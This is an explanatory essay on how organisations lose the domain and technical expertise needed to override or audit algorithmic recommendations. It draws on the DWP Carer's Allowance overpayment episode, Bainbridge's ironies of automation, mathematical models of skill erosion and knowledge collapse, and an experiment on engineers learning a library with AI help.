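# How organisations lose the expertise to challenge their algorithms, and what preserves it

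## What it takes to challenge an algorithm's recommendation

Many public bodies and companies use software that recommends a decision, score or ranking, which a person then accepts or rejects. Benefit offices use it to choose which claims to check, and hospitals use it to mark suspect regions on scans. The person who makes the final decision is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require such a person for high-risk uses. Catching mistakes takes skills that people keep through practice and that organisations keep by hiring, training and writing things down. The software can weaken both the skills and these ways of keeping them, even when it works well.

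### A debt that may not exist

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2025 it paid £83.30 a week, and a carer who earned more than £196 in a week, after tax and certain expenses, lost the whole payment for that week. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, receives earnings data from the tax authority, and software uses it to generate alerts about carers who seem to have earned too much. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) reports that an algorithm ranked these alerts and chose the next one for each caseworker, who had to finish it before taking another.

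Suppose an alert concerns a carer who took home £230, £160, £230, £160 and £180 in five successive weeks (invented figures, but real rules). Two of those weeks exceed the limit, so a week-by-week reading produces a debt of £166.60. If the earnings are averaged over the five weeks, they come to £192 a week and the carer owes nothing. Regulations from 1996 allow an officer to average fluctuating earnings over a recognisable cycle of work or, if there isn't one, over five weeks or another period that gives a more accurate figure. Deducting the cost of a uniform, or of paying someone else to provide care during a shift, might reduce the earnings further. The alert only flags pay above the limit, but if the officer adds nothing to it, the result is a recommendation to recover money that the carer may not legally owe, even though the arithmetic is correct.

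DWP staff routinely investigated alerts. Of the 50,000 they investigated in 2022–23, only 12,600 led them to detect or prevent an overpayment, partly because many carers had already reported the change. But DWP's 2020 internal guidance set such narrow conditions for averaging carers' earnings that several staff told Sayce they had never had a case, and the team that handled the alerts did not routinely average at all. In 2026, DWP conceded in *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* that its guidance from April 2015 to September 2025 "did not accurately reflect the law". It began reviewing more than 200,000 cases and expected that about 25,000 carers could have debts reduced, cancelled or refunded.

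Sayce found no evidence that the earnings data were wrong. She attributes the episode to unclear regulations, flawed guidance and weak leadership, so it doesn't prove that automation erodes skills. It does show how much knowledge and freedom an officer would have needed to say no.

A challenge is any informed attempt to show that a system is wrong, either in one case (through an override or an appeal) or as a whole (through an audit, a suspension or a withdrawal). In an override, an authorised person departs from the system's recommendation in a single case. A successful challenge needs five things.

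- Domain expertise is the ability to decide the cases themselves without the system. Here it means knowing the averaging rule, spotting a cycle of work in a run of payslips, and knowing which expenses count.
- Technical expertise is the ability to examine how a system was built, what data it uses and how it behaves. DWP's ranking algorithm used two inputs, the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, and ignored how far pay exceeded the limit. An officer who knows this will not mistake a high place in the queue for a large debt.
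- Access to the evidence: payslips, expenses and the carer's own account of her working pattern. DWP staff had to move between several computer systems that did not connect, copying information by hand.
- Time, since working out an average takes longer than accepting a figure.
- Authority to depart from the recommendation. The regulations gave officers a discretion which the 2020 guidance all but removed.

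Spending money on one of these does little to make up for a shortage of another. Authority without expertise can even do harm, because an officer may override a correct recommendation and introduce an error.

Researchers on human oversight have identified much the same requirements. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act on it, and be in a situation where some action is feasible. They count willingness to intervene as part of being able to act, which is easy to forget when writing a job description. They also distinguish correcting single outputs from monitoring a system's behaviour across many cases. A caseworker who sees one alert at a time could correct one carer's debt, but she would be unlikely to discover that the same mistake affected thousands of files.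 Someone has to compare outcomes in bulk to find that, ideally through an independent audit by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who run it.

So the knowledge needed to challenge a recommendation belongs to the organisation as much as to the officer. Institutional expertise means the domain and technical expertise that an organisation can call on, including its records, routines and means of training successors. It can be weak even when individual staff are skilled. At DWP, different teams analysed policy, operations and fraud, and Sayce found no single team with expertise across all the data systems.

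### Automation bias and skill erosion

Suppose the officer accepts the £166.60 debt. The file would look the same whether the cause was automation bias or skill erosion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite contrary evidence, and it occurs in people whose skills are intact. The officer may know how to average earnings but not have done it, because the figure came from a system that is usually right. Skill erosion is the decline of a skill through lack of practice. She may once have known how to average earnings but lost the ability after years without doing it.

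Pilots are the standard example of automation bias in skilled people. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation misled them. The pilots had the information to detect the fault and could read their instruments, but they did not cross-check them.

To tell the two apart, an organisation has to give the officer a case without the recommendation. An officer with intact skills will decide it properly. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) lists slower and less competent work without automation as the sign of lost skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it discusses, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. But an organisation will see the decline only if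 it kept those assessments and tests people again without the system.

The remedies differ too. A manager can address automation bias by changing how staff encounter the recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people agree with a system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own, so one obvious step is to withhold the recommendation until the officer has written down her own decision. Neither this nor a warning to stay vigilant helps an officer who can no longer reach a sound decision, because she needs practice. Conversely, a refresher course in averaging wouldn't help an officer who already knew how to average but didn't do it.

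In practice, over-reliance and loss of skill reinforce each other. *AI as Teammate* describes skill erosion as the accumulated result of many acts of delegation, each reasonable on its own. In their review of the medical literature, *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that some writers treat over-reliance as the cause of lost skill and others as the consequence. Both are probably right. If so, a single measurement taken years after a system arrived will not show which came first.

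### Four routes of loss

An institution's skills erode through disuse. Staff who stop deciding a certain kind of case get worse at it, and if they all stop together, so does the office as a whole.

Missed learning, which Natali and colleagues call "upskilling inhibition", occurs when newcomers don't acquire a skill because the system does the work that would have taught them. Juniors are so exposed because in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that organisations are likely to hand these tasks to software first. In a benefits office, they would be the plain cases of fluctuating pay, on which a recruit learns to see a pattern before meeting a difficult one. A veteran can refresh a rusty skill, but the recruit never learned it, and there is no earlier assessment of the recruit's work to compare with the present and show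 a decline.

Recommendations also become harder to challenge when the people who know the reasons behind them leave. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations under stress depend on people who understand why their systems behave as they do and how past decisions shaped them. The paper is mostly argument and concerns firms that replace staff with AI, but the point also applies to rules. By 2025 Sayce could not establish why DWP had introduced its averaging guidance five years earlier. The people involved may have moved on, or nobody may have recorded the reasons. Either way, an officer who wanted to dispute the guidance could not have found out what it was for.

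An organisation depends on its vendor when only the vendor can explain, test or change the system. DWP avoided this in one respect because its own analysts wrote the ranking algorithm, so the department could name the two inputs when Sayce asked. An agency that had bought the ranking as a sealed product would have had to ask the seller. Such an agency may still be able to stop using the product. In a hospital example that Gaube and colleagues work through, the clinical lead suspends a faulty diagnostic tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. But suspension is realistic only while the radiologists can still read the scans alone, so vendor dependence and the loss of domain expertise reinforce each other. Regulators face a similar problem. According to the World Economic Forum piece, the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

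An institution can lose a skill faster than any of its members do. Suppose only one officer in a unit of twenty still knows how to work out a cycle of earnings from payslips. When she retires, the unit loses the skill, although the other nineteen know as much as they did before. The loss can also be gradual. If two veterans leave each year and their replacements have only ever worked with the system, then after five years half the unit has never decided a case alone. Annual tests of the remaining veterans would show no decline, because none of them has forgotten anything.

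Withdrawing the software does not restore the lost expertise. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what remains when organisations remove a system expecting their old capability to return, then find they are short of skilled staff and of knowledge that was never written down. Unlike an individual, though, an institution can preserve a skill that most of its staff have lost, if it has a few specialists who stay in practice, decent records and a way of training successors.

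### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the thinking about these problems goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

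Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may now perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they should be more skilled than average.

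Knowledge deteriorates in the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They mostly forget classroom teaching that they don't practise. Bainbridge therefore warned that the automated plants of her day, which former manual operators were monitoring, were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. An operator who is not controlling the plant also lacks a current picture of its state. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time.

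The operator's remaining task is to monitor the system. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens, so an alarm has to do the monitoring, and someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more serious problem is that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and weighs more factors, and Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, but if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should settle the matter.

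She argued that automation removes the easy parts of the work, leaves people the rare hard parts, and takes away the practice that would have prepared them. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. One of her suggestions was a short period of manual control in every shift. In an office, staff get the equivalent practice only from cases they decide without seeing the system's recommendation, and the fraction of cases decided this way is the unaided share.

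Bainbridge wrote about process plants, but her account of how knowledge depends on feedback seems to apply to a benefits office, and more strongly than her points about manual control. The officer has some advantages over a plant operator. She can put a file down and look up the regulation, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when nobody hurried them. But an operator in manual control often sees the effect of an action within seconds, while an officer who wrongly confirms a debt may never hear of the mistake, because the carer has one month to ask for a reconsideration and some carers miss the deadline.

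Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how quickly people lose their skills. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch counted some 1,800 works citing hers and judged the problems still unresolved. He had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and he drew on accidents as well as research. The citations show that Bainbridge's work was influential, but not that she was right. Mitchell and colleagues have since extended her argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own.

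In medicine, Natali and colleagues call conclusive evidence limited. The 22 papers in the systematic part of their review were interview studies, reviews, conceptual essays and opinion pieces. They also record the opposing view, that AI is an aid like the stethoscope and that doctors' skills will change more than they decline. This is partly right, because losing a skill that nobody needs does little harm. But people still need to be able to recognise a system's mistakes as long as it makes them and a named person answers for them.

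### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical model can show what follows if skill grows with practice and fades without it, but not whether real skills behave that way. Experiments can isolate the software's effect on learning or on catching errors, usually over hours or weeks. Observing professionals at work covers longer periods and real stakes, but leaves room for rival explanations. For instance, a low override rate may mean that the system is good or that the staff are passive. Case histories, such as that of an accounting firm that lost a skill and rebuilt it, are the best source on how a whole institution changes over years, but they cannot show how common the change is.

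## Mathematical models of how skill is lost

Losing some skill may be acceptable if the software improves enough, but a smaller improvement can leave people worse off. In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 4% are wrong. Its staff catch 70% of the 400 errors, so 120 get through. The office then installs a better version that is wrong only 2% of the time. Staff see fewer errors, get out of the habit of finding them, and now catch only 30%. Of the 200 errors, 140 get through, so claimants are worse off than before.

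If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and s is the share of those errors that staff catch, then uncaught errors make up e(1 − s) of all cases. An upgrade does harm when the share of errors that staff miss, 1 − s, grows by a larger factor than e shrinks. In the example, e halved, while the share missed rose from 30% to 70%. The rate of uncaught errors would have stayed the same if staff had still caught 40% of errors.

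The formula also shows when lost skill stops mattering. If the new version were wrong in fewer than 1.2% of cases, fewer than 120 errors would get through even if staff caught none of them. An office in that position could reasonably ask why it pays people to check. But the formula treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out the correct recommendations that staff wrongly overturn. To know e, the office also needs someone who can still tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

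### How much unaided practice a skill needs

The drop from 70% to 30% was an assumption. To derive such a figure, a model needs a rule for how skill changes. Let s also measure the staff's skill, from 0 to 1, and let h be the unaided share of cases. Suppose that practice builds skill at a rate of 0.3 a year and disuse wears it away at 0.1 a year (invented figures again). One simple rule is

ds/dt = 0.3h(1 − s) − 0.1(1 − h)s

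where ds/dt is the speed at which skill changes. The learning term, on the left, is larger when staff decide more cases unaided and when they have more left to learn. The forgetting term is larger when they lean on the system more and have more to lose. Skill settles where the two cancel out, and for h = 0.2 that happens at 0.43. It takes a long time to get there. An office that began with full skill would still be at 0.80 after three years and 0.71 after five, so an early review might conclude that little had changed.

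This can be called the textbook equation, because learning in it does not depend on how much skill the office already has. A recruit with a case file and a good manual makes progress even if nobody nearby can help her. Much learning at work isn't like that. A recruit tries to find the cycle in a carer's earnings, and a colleague who knows how to do it tells her where she went wrong. If learning needs existing skill, the learning term gains an extra factor s:

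ds/dt = 0.3hs(1 − s) − 0.1(1 − h)s

In this apprenticeship equation, skill falls towards zero whenever h is below 0.25, because forgetting is then faster than learning at every level of skill. The threshold is the decay rate divided by the sum of the learning and decay rates, here 0.1/0.4.

| Unaided share | Long-run skill, textbook equation | Long-run skill, apprenticeship equation |
|---|---|---|
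| 10% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The two equations differ even more on recovery. Suppose skill has sunk to 0.01 and the office switches the system off, so that staff decide everything themselves. Skill returns to 0.5 in a little over two years under the textbook equation, but takes about fifteen under the apprenticeship equation. Under the latter, an office whose skill had reached exactly zero would never recover without hiring someone from outside. So whether there is a trap depends on the assumption about learning, at least while the office keeps h fixed. An organisation has some influence over which equation describes it, since worked examples, recorded reasons and outside trainers all let people learn without skilled colleagues.

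### When reliance responds to results

Few offices fix the share of work that staff do without the system. People tend to use a system more when it does better than they do, which leaves them less practice. As their skill declines, they rely on the system even more.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates a share of her tasks to an AI system and adjusts that share according to whose work scores better. If she never adjusted it, her skill would settle at a single level, given by the same formula as in the textbook equation. When she adjusts it, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A learner who is worse than the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind. She can still avoid losing her skill if she starts out delegating little, because practice may make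 her better than the AI before she gets into the habit of delegating.

The worker's long-run skill depends on where she starts. A beginner can end up in the low-skill outcome after modest delegation, while an expert has to delegate heavily to end up there. A more capable AI leads to the low-skill outcome from more starting points and lengthens the period in which delegation seems to help. Huang and Vishnoi present this as a qualitative picture and did not calibrate it to real people, so the all-or-nothing endpoints should not be taken literally.

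Imitation among colleagues can also produce a trap. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person works either alone, with results as good as their skill, or with AI, with results of a fixed value b. From time to time, each person looks at a colleague and tends to copy whoever is doing better. Skill follows the textbook equation, so learning never depends on existing skill. A population of experts, each with skill 1, adopts AI only if b exceeds 1, meaning that AI-assisted work is better than expert work. But once everyone has switched and lost their skill, they go back only if b drops much lower, below 0.32 in the main example. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and produces poor work for a while, so few colleagues copy her, and she may well return to AI before she has improved. When b is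 between 0.32 and 1, both ways of working sustain themselves, and which one prevails depends on the population's history.

How quickly people relearn determines whether they can return from dependence on AI. Doubling the relearning rate in Lambiotte's model raised the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting did not change that threshold, but it made it easier for a population to tip into dependence. With b at 0.6, making forgetting four times faster lowered the tipping point from 71% of people using AI to 48%.

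It also matters who holds the remaining skill. Lambiotte simulated groups in which 70% of members used AI and average skill was 0.6. The groups ended in opposite states depending on how that skill was spread. Skill held by someone working without AI had about three times the influence of the same amount held by an AI user, whose skill kept eroding. An office that tests all its staff and reports the average would miss this difference. A few specialists who never use the system may help a recovery more than the same amount of expertise spread among its users would.

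Even a temporary advantage for AI can create lasting dependence on it. Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. If the increase lasted about 16 time units or longer, the population usually kept using AI afterwards. If people reconsidered their habits weekly, 16 time units would be about four months, but skills would then adapt in about five weeks, which is surely too fast for most professional expertise.

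These results qualify the conclusion from the two equations. The learning assumption alone determines whether there is a trap only if the unaided share is fixed. When people choose the share themselves, a trap can exist even if anyone can learn from a textbook. The results also suggest a reason for an organisation to set the share by rule instead of leaving it to each officer's judgement of what works best, since a rule stops falling skill from increasing reliance.

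### The enrichment paradox and its 20% figure

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, combine both sources of trouble in one model. Their skill equation adds a small term to the apprenticeship equation so that people can relearn from nothing, though very slowly. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person and when other people delegate. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability, measured against a human expert, is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. Changing the other assumptions moved the steepest decline to AI capabilities between about 0.82 and 0.92.

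GPT-4 had already passed the 0.85 threshold in March 2023, based on the paper's conversion of test scores. The threshold is therefore not much use as a warning about future systems, and it is still unknown whether the collapse happens.

In the paper's simulation, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline. This figure is a model output, not a workplace measurement. It is also relative, so it can sound better than it is. If the baseline left capability at 0.16, for example, 92% more would be about 0.31.

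The evidence behind the model is thin too. Park and colleagues fitted it to four fields, including medicine and aviation, by choosing a forgetting rate for each that reproduced one observed decline. A freely chosen rate can always match a single observation, and they concede that such fits have zero degrees of freedom. In aviation, they counted the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability, but the share of pilots who fail does not measure how much capability has been lost.

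A broader test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted these 102 scores well with only three parameters. But much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022, including the pandemic closures before the last round of tests. With the fitted learning rate of 0.013 and forgetting rate of 0.004, the threshold formula for the apprenticeship equation implies that people need to do about 24% of the work unaided. Uncertainty in the learning rate alone widens this to between 10% and 33%, so even if the model is correct, the data are too imprecise to determine whether 20% is enough.

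### What a manager would choose

Skill can also decline because someone knowingly decides to let it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who knows exactly how skill will erode and chooses how much of a worker's job to hand to AI. In the model, skill follows the textbook equation with equal rates of learning and forgetting, so an analyst who uses AI half the time ends up with half her potential skill. Part of the AI's contribution is the same for every user, and part grows with the user's expertise. Drafting reports from a template relies mostly on the first part, and advising a client on strategy relies mostly on the second.

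This example assumes a tool that helps novices and experts equally. Its expertise-independent gain is 1, equal to a fully skilled worker's unaided output, and the other values come from one of the paper's figures. The manager's best choice is to hand over an eighth of the work. Output immediately rises to 1.11, but skill then falls to 0.875 and output settles at 0.98, slightly below where it began. The manager still counts this as a success because the gains come early and he or she discounts the future at 10% per period.

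Caosun and Aral call this outcome "steady-state loss". With those values, it occurs whenever the tool's gain is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below this range the manager doesn't adopt the tool, and above it the tool is good enough to leave everyone permanently better off. For a less patient manager who discounts at 50%, the range widens to about 0.38 to 1.63.

Caosun and Aral call the loss an augmentation trap when the manager who decides on AI use does not bear it, either because the manager has a shorter horizon than the worker or because the manager ignores what the skill is worth elsewhere. The worker then ends up worse off than without AI. A public manager who expects to change posts in two years, while the staff and the claimants remain, seems an obvious example of the shorter horizon. Caosun and Aral also find that when output depends less on expertise, experienced workers can reach their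 full potential while less experienced ones lose all their skill. This again happens with textbook learning, because the best amount of AI use depends on how skilled the worker already is.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that needs people because its AI sometimes fails. It separates progress in capability, meaning how good the AI's output is when it works, from progress in reliability, meaning how often it works. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker, which the paper calls engagement. The AI outperforms her when it is working, so engagement lowers output today, but it maintains the skill the firm will need when the AI fails.

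Her skill holds steady only if her engagement reaches γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the rate of erosion, φ the rate of learning and π the probability that the AI fails. With values from the paper's examples (γ = 0.3, φ = 0.5), she needs engagement of 75% if the system fails one time in five, and 92% if it fails one time in twenty. The required engagement rises as the system becomes more reliable, which is Bainbridge's irony. The formula rests on the assumption that people learn best from a system that mostly works and sometimes fails. Singh and colleagues show that the result also holds for a range of other learning rules, though not for all of them.

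A firm might not pay for that much engagement. If workers can't leave, it engages them only to have a fallback, and it values the fallback less as the AI becomes more reliable. The AI's capability makes no difference, because in this version of the model workers' skill matters only when the AI is down. The firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they cost the least to bring up to a usable level, and it aims no higher than that.

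Allowing workers to change employers can reverse this. If two firms pay the same wage for the same skill, the one whose jobs build more skill attracts more staff. In the model's final period, when a fallback has no further value, the firms direct practice towards the more skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's standard. A more capable AI now raises engagement, while a more reliable one can raise or lower it. But if workers care little about the skills a job offers, mobility only discourages training, because trained workers may take their skills elsewhere. One of two identical firms can even end up training workers whom the other recruits.

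This part of the model may not suit public bodies, even though they usually have fixed pay bands. Few other employers want the exact skill of an officer who decides Carer's Allowance claims, so her department looks more like the firm whose workers can't leave, and its reason to keep her in practice weakens as the software improves. The model also assumes that everyone can see when the AI has failed. A mistaken debt looks just like a correct one, so the officer doesn't know to take over and gets no practice from it. Maintaining skill when errors are silent therefore probably takes more engagement than the formula implies.

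### A supervisor who never finds out

These models also assume that people can see how well the machine performs. De Véricourt and Gürkan dropped that assumption. Their model, as *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) summarises it, follows a decision-maker's belief about a machine's performance and her decisions to overrule it. She is subject to verification bias because her own decisions affect which cases she learns the truth about. In a benefits office, an officer who pursues an alert finds out whether the carer had been overpaid, while one who dismisses it closes the file and may never learn.

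De Véricourt and Gürkan identified situations in which even a perfectly rational decision-maker never learns the machine's true performance and keeps overruling it some of the time indefinitely. More experience doesn't help, because it adds more of the same lopsided evidence. Frequent overruling therefore doesn't prove that staff have kept their skill or that the machine needs correcting. To work out e(1 − s), an office also needs someone to check a sample of cases in full, whichever way the officer decided them, because its ordinary files aren't enough.

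### Knowledge collapse

A department that has lost a skill can hire someone who still has it, as long as such people exist. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to the knowledge that a whole profession or community shares. It is a theoretical working paper that has not been peer-reviewed.

The model separates general knowledge, which is useful in every case, from context-specific knowledge about the case at hand. In medicine, general knowledge covers diseases and treatments, and context-specific knowledge covers one patient's symptoms. For Carer's Allowance, it would be the difference between knowing how averaging works and knowing which shifts a particular carer did in March. A good decision needs both. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, so a list of symptoms would be no help to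 someone who knows no medicine.

People acquire specific and general knowledge through the same effort. An officer who works through a difficult file learns about that carer and also something about carers' earnings in general, which colleagues and successors can use. But she is rewarded only for getting the file right. Her contribution to general knowledge is an externality, a benefit to others that she doesn't take into account when deciding how hard to work. So even before AI is introduced, people put in less effort than would be best for the community.

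AI enters the basic model as advice about the individual case. The better the advice, the less an officer gains by working the case out herself, so she makes less effort. Her decision today may well improve, but she also adds less to the common stock. That stock needs constant topping up because rules, diseases and markets change. In the model it evolves as

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where X is the precision of general knowledge now and X′ its precision in the next period. Here e stands for each person's effort and no longer for an error rate. I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches the community, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. With no effort, X shrinks every period. A smaller X then discourages effort further, since the details of a case mean less to someone who lacks the general picture.

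This feedback can destroy the stock if people cut their effort sharply enough when the reward for it falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% drop in the return to effort reduces effort by about 4%. When knowledge is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain the stock shrinks in proportion to X², while the effort people choose to make shrinks in proportion to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort therefore shrinks faster than needed effort, and a small stock dwindles to nothing.

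Below that line, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but the community always settles at some positive level. Above it, the outcome depends on whether the AI's accuracy passes a threshold. If accuracy is below the threshold, there are two stable states, and a community keeps its knowledge only if it starts with enough. Once accuracy passes the threshold, the high-knowledge state disappears and general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The advice about individual cases may still be excellent, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it. Because the long-run level drops abruptly at the threshold, a modest improvement in the software could have a very large effect, and steady results up to that point would not show that further improvement was safe.

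An elasticity above 4 is a strong response, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure it. They note that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, keep effort from falling far when incentives weaken. If so, total collapse is less likely in licensed professions than in work that people learn entirely on the job, including much of public administration. Even with a low elasticity, people's long-run welfare eventually falls as the advice gets more accurate, and it falls to zero in the limit of perfect advice.

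In the model, moderately accurate AI advice helps and extremely accurate advice harms, so the best level of accuracy lies below the collapse threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could hold the advice to that level by adding noise to it. If the community's knowledge had already fallen too low, the regulator would first withhold all advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. A health regulator seems unlikely to tell doctors that it has deliberately made their software worse. Withholding advice in a fraction of cases would also preserve the incentive to learn, without degrading the advice in the rest.

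Better pooling of knowledge has no such drawback. When more people share what they learn, each person's effort adds to a larger common stock, which makes effort more worthwhile and lets the community tolerate more accurate AI before its shared knowledge collapses. For benefits officers, pooling might mean a shared file of difficult cases with the reasons for each decision. The returns diminish quickly, though, because in very large communities the tolerable accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of people who pool, so doubling the accuracy requires squaring the number of people. People may also stop contributing to the places where pooling happens. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, declined as people took their questions to AI tools.

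The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, an assumption Acemoglu and colleagues relax in two extensions. If AI produces reliable new general knowledge, the community's general knowledge ends at a low level instead of zero. If AI improves pooling fast enough as it becomes more accurate, their result no longer holds. This matters most in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check whether a new result is right. There is no comparable check on whether an officer has read a regulation as a tribunal would.

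### Auditors and apprentices

An organisation that has lost expertise might turn to outside auditors. Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss auditors, but their argument extends to them. To judge whether a system calculates debts correctly, an audit team needs someone who could have decided the cases, and people mostly learn that by deciding cases or by training under those who did. If every office stops deciding cases, the auditors recruit from the same shrinking pool and consult the same ageing manuals. Their independence protects them from pressure but doesn't give them the knowledge they need. They could still show statistically that the system assigns debts to one group more often than to another, but they would struggle to identify which debts were wrong.

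How exposed people are to losing the skill depends on where they learned the work. The model divides people into "islands" that share knowledge internally but not with each other. A charity adviser who helps carers appeal also has to work out average earnings, and she stays in practice if her charity doesn't use the department's software. An audit body that recruited people like her would draw on a separate stock of knowledge, but it would lose that protection if the charities began to rely on similar software.

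A serious criticism of the model is that it leaves out overlapping generations. Each cohort works for one period and leaves behind only the knowledge the community has pooled. In a real profession, careers overlap for decades. This should slow any collapse, because people who trained before the system arrived can keep using and sharing what they know for another twenty or thirty years. But overlap also lets juniors pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside seniors. People can't fully write this knowledge down, such as a sense that a set of payslips doesn't fit the story that comes with it. The model has no way to pass on knowledge like this, so it may overstate how much expertise improved pooling could preserve.

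In a 2025 model by Ide, as Acemoglu and colleagues summarise it, firms can choose to automate entry-level tasks, and doing so can reduce the economy's long-term growth because novices no longer acquire tacit knowledge from working with experts. Firms may notice this missed learning only after the experts who could have trained successors have left.

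## Experiments on learning and error detection with AI help

In the models above, people learn less when software does part of the work. Experimenters can check this assumption by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI help, then giving everyone the same test without AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, for instance by being busier or less interested in the task.

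### Software engineers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment with 52 software engineers. All used the programming language Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

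Participants who had used the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since the paper also gives it as 4.15 marks out of 27, about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in about one such experiment in a hundred. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because each group had only 26 people. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. The paper had not been peer reviewed when *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported on it in June.

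The engineers who used AI gained little to offset the lost learning. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although all 26 of them completed both tasks and four of the engineers without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions that asked the engineers to diagnose errors in code, which reviewers of AI-written code also have to do. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI made more errors of their own (a median of three, against one for those with AI) and had to fix them. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding concepts that the quiz covered. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not committed in advance to breaking down the scores by type of question, so the finding about diagnosing errors is weaker than the overall one.

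The experiment measured missed learning rather than skill erosion, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. The AI group scored lower even among engineers with seven or more years of experience. Experienced staff become beginners again whenever their tools change, and the same should be true when rules change. If a benefits office's software applies a new regulation from the day it takes effect, even the most experienced officers may never learn to apply it themselves.

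### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Got the code first, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
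| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant repeatedly check or fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly level with the engineers who had no AI. The twelve in the last three averaged about 33%. The engineers chose how to work, so these averages don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. The more able or curious engineers may have asked conceptual questions, and they might have done well anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI use in elite training, accepts the average effect of AI as causal but treats the difference between patterns of use as descriptive. Anthropic makes no causal claim about that difference either.

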